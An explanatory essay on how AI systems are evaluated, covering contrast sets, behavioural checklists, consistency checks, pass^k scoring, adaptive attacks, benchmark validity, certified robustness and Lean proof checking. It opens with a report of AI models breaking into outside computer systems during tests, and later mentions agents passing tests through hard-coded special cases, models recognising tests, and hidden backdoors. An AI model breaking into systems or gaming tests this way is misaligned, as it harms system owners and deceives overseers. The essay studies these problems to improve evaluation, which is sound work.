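In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems, and its first search missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had overlooked some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and those contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, had Claude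 review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that rate is low partly because the model probably couldn't reach an outside system in most of them, and so couldn't have broken into one. In the first 141,000 transcripts, where Anthropic believed the model might have had access, there were three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Anyone who quotes a record of use should therefore count the occasions on which the failure could have happened. Even the rate of one in 47,000 isn't a good forecast for other settings, because all four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner.

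The incidents provided information that earlier tests had not. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed its greater uncertainty to the recent incidents.

A record of use also applies only to the version and conditions it comes from, as KataGo's losses to ring attacks showed. When a developer replaces a model, the old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike, and companies now release new versions every few months. A model that handles a million requests a day for six months will answer about 180 million. If it fails on none of them, its failure rate is probably below one in 60 million.

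That is an excellent record if each failure costs a customer a few pounds. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, users would bear that risk for the months it took to build the record.

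## How tests can be made to carry more weight

Failures after release can harm users, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from tests beforehand. Some change the questions or the scoring, and others use attackers to find failures. Certified robustness and machine-checked verification go further by replacing part of the testing with proof.

### Paired questions and templates

Small changes to a question can expose shortcuts that an ordinary test misses. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner and colleagues, 2020) proposed that test writers should also alter some of their questions slightly, so that the right answer changes. The altered versions of a question form its *contrast set*.

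In one test, a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One true sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is meant to change the system's answer without changing the correct one.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten tests. Most alterations took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 of them would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. The table shows the results for three tests. In the last column, a system gets credit only if it answers the original question and all its altered versions correctly.

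| Task | Original questions | Altered questions | Original and all altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about photographs | 76% | 61% | 30% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94% | 84% | 78% |
| Ambiguous grammar | 65% | 46% | 17% |

The most revealing result came from the grammar test, in which the program had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. The program got both versions right 17% of the time, compared with the roughly 30% expected if its errors had been unrelated. The scores imply that it got the altered version right about 27% of the time when it had been right about the original, and about 81% when it had been wrong. It was mostly attaching "with" to the same word in both versions,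 regardless of the words that followed.

People did nearly as well on the altered questions as on the originals. On four of the tests, their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the alterations hadn't made the questions much harder. The people tested were the researchers themselves, though they didn't answer questions they had written. The programs are now old, but *Humanity's First Exam* uses a similar method on current models.

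Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a system lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every possible variation. Passing is still some evidence of the ability, provided that systems with the suspected shortcut would usually fail.

A different problem is that an average score hides which abilities a system lacks. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, gave testers a grid to fill in. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

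- A *minimum functionality test* asks simple questions with known answers.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- A *directional test* makes a change that should push the answer a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for example, shouldn't make it seem more positive.

A computer can generate test questions in bulk from templates. For example, it can turn "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" into hundreds of sentences such as "I didn't love the food".

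Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judged whether a text was positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three products failed between 90% and 100% of the time. Two research models also failed on many simple negated sentences, although they had been over 90% accurate on the negated sentences in a standard test.

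The grid helped testers find more serious faults in a two-hour experiment with 18 participants, split into three groups of six. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 serious faults in a model, those given a list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from reminding testers what to test. The groups were small, but Microsoft's own team also found many new faults in a five-hour session, in a product it had already tested extensively.

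### Checks that need no answer key

Contrast sets and templates require a tester who knows the right answers, or at least how they should change. That becomes difficult when a system is better than any person at its task, or when it predicts events that haven't happened yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggested checking whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, the tester knows before the tournament that at least one forecast is wrong.

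The general rule is that whenever some inputs stand in a relation P, the right answers to them must stand in a relation Q. If f(x) is the system's answer to x, the check is

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) holds.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. A program's estimate of who will win shouldn't change much when a player makes the move the program recommends. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's estimate changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.2% of 400,000 positions. But some of those failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. Once the move was on the board, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

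Forecasting offers many such checks, because probabilities must be arithmetically consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, then calculated how much a gambler could be certain of winning by betting against the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which total 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A gambler who bet on each range separately and against the combined range at those odds would profit whatever the share did.

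The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least consistent. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence than failing one, because a system can be consistently wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of their checks. They also found that some checks were much better guides to accuracy than others. Inconsistency about conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for the check that the probabilities of an event and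 its opposite add up to 100%.

Improving a system on one check doesn't reliably improve anything else. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen checks. It did better on those checks, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate. Testers should therefore keep some checks that developers haven't used to improve the system.

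### Scoring by repeated success

A system that succeeds 90% of the time sounds dependable, but a customer who gives it eight tasks may see things differently. If its tries are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

An average score on single tries may not show whether a system succeeds consistently at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all of k tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. An agent that completes a task on seven tries out of eight scores 1 on pass@8 and 0 on pass^8.

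Yao and colleagues applied the measure to customer-service agents. A language model played the customer, the agent followed a shop's or an airline's rules, and a program checked whether the agent had left the database in the correct state. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries. The model is old, but the gap illustrates how much less consistent an agent can be than its single-try score suggests.

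Even so, 25% is much higher than the 2% or so we would expect if the eight tries were independent and every task equally hard. GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

Repeating the same task reveals random failures, but it doesn't show how a system handles different wording or a broken connection. Rabanser and colleagues therefore test these separately, by rephrasing instructions and causing faults in the tools that agents use. They also leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could otherwise get a high average score.

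### Attackers that adapt to each defence

A developer can collect all the known attacks on a system, train the system to resist them and report that none works any more. The report may be true, but it overstates how robust the system is, because the next attacker can design a new attack against the retrained version. KataGo's defences against ring attacks failed in this way.

A better test starts after the developer has finished the defence. Attackers learn how the defence works and look for a way round it. The tester reports how often they succeeded and how much time, computing power and access they had. If an attacker fails after an afternoon, that is only weak evidence that a determined team would fail after a month.

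A guided search can find inconsistencies more often than random sampling. Fluri and colleagues looked for chess positions that the engine Leela evaluated differently when the board was rotated or mirrored. Random sampling found a difference above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions. Using a program that repeatedly altered positions to increase the difference raised the rate to 0.09%.

They also tested a model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict, but rewording the fact it relied on most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. The researchers could find that fact only by looking inside the model, so a tester without that access would have thought the model much more stable.

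A fixed set of questions is fairer than adaptive attacks for comparing systems, because questions designed to defeat one model exploit that model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model to write contrast sets for this reason. But testing whether a particular system will withstand attack requires attackers who study that system, and even if they fail, a successful attack may still exist.

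### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Careful scoring can't rescue a test that measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
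- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

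Questions from a respectable source can still mislead, as Bean and colleagues illustrate with benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. Their eight recommendations for test-makers include defining the ability being tested precisely, measuring other skills the test requires separately, and examining errors to see whether they come from a lack of that ability.

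According to one review of benchmarks, GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, is a generally valid test of school mathematics but less clearly a test of "logical reasoning", because solving the problems also takes arithmetic and reading comprehension. The review's advice is sensible, but the review counted how often researchers followed good practice and didn't test whether benchmarks that follow it predict performance better.

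*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical way to examine validity. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models, and should agree less closely with scores for other abilities. Agreement alone doesn't establish validity, because the scores would also agree if models could use the same shortcut on all the benchmarks.

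### Looking at how a system succeeds

A programming agent can pass the same tests either by fixing the underlying fault or by adding special cases that produce the expected answers. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, use this example to argue that testers should study an agent's actions, their context and the strategy behind them, as well as its score.

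They put the problem formally. Let M be the score and φ the property that matters, such as robustness. If two agents A and B have

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B),

then the score can't identify the property. The tester needs another measurement that differs between them. For the programming agents, it could be the size and structure of their edits. In other cases the tester has to change the environment. Cherep and colleagues describe controllers for walking robots that scored about as well as a simple rhythm generator that ignored the robot's sensors. When the sensor readings became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, while the generator kept working.

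The same method can also show what influences an agent's choices. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers altered prices, ratings and other cues on shopping websites. The agents reacted to all of them far more strongly than human shoppers did, which a record of completed purchases wouldn't have shown.

Cherep and colleagues propose this research programme as a complement to benchmarks, and much of it still needs reliable automatic tools. Records of actions help only where different strategies lead to different actions, so they may not reveal that a model is following its grader or has recognised the test. Probes can sometimes help in such cases.

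### Certified robustness

However many attacks a tester tries, someone may find another that works. *Certified robustness* rules this out for one kind of attack, with a proof that no change up to a given size in a particular input can alter the system's answer.

The simple panda classifier from the discussion of altered pictures shows what such a proof looks like. It multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight whose average size is 0.1, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. If an attacker can move each input by at most ε, the total can fall by at most

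10,000 × 0.1 × ε = 1,000ε.

A picture that scores 5 therefore remains a panda under every change with ε below 0.005, including changes that nobody has thought of.

Deep networks are harder to certify. Fluri and colleagues note that proving that small adversarial changes can't alter a network's answers is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. One practical alternative, *randomised smoothing*, turns the network into a new classifier that is easier to analyse. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network label each one and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely affects the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

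If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers in the picture.

Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 99% of the copies get the label "panda". The certified size is then 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In a small picture of 3,072 numbers, that allows every number to change by about 0.01 at once. More noise can increase the certified size, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. In practice the user estimates p from a sample of copies, which leaves a small, known chance that the certificate is wrong.

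Certification can protect against some backdoors that no efficient tester could find. If the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example smoothed its loan program itself, a secret change to an application couldn't alter the decision as long as the change was within the certified size, whatever the builder had hidden in the program.

A certificate doesn't cover larger changes, even ones that look small to a person. Turning a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by far more than 0.01. Size is also hard to define for text, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse the right answer. A stable answer can also be wrong. For example, a program that labels every picture "panda" is perfectly robust but mislabels every picture of anything else.

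### Checking the answer instead of the system

A system's reliability matters much less if users can reliably check each of its answers. Mathematics is the clearest case. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no mathematician can personally check everything. Lean eases this bottleneck by checking proofs written as code. Its creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that it relies on a small trusted core, called the kernel, and that other programs can independently check exported proofs.

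People can produce a checked proof without understanding it. De Moura quotes two mathematicians who resolved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize and said they had used ChatGPT to "vibe code a Lean proof". People can also check a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked others to formalise a proof of his that he still slightly doubted. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean, with only minor corrections, before fully understanding the argument.

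AI companies now use the same safeguard. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker examines every step. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each solution came with a Lean certificate.

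In OpenAI's much larger release in October, only about 45% of the 722 manuscripts (roughly 325) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). People easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean rejects any step that a wrong sign makes invalid. For a manuscript without such code, readers have to rely on experts' checks or on the model's record. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the errors found within a day.

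If the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, however, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong result. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement carefully, as the experts did with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

A dependable checker also changes which score matters. A model that finds a correct proof on only 10% of independent tries has about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one in 50, and the checker can discard the failures. Pass@k is the useful measure here, even though the model's pass^k would be close to zero. A customer-service agent can't rely on repeated tries in the same way, because a failed try may already have cancelled the wrong flight.

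Outside mathematics, most checks cover only part of what the user wants. The program that graded agents on *τ-bench* checked the final database and searched the agent's messages for required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass after breaking the shop's rules by returning a customer's order without asking for confirmation.
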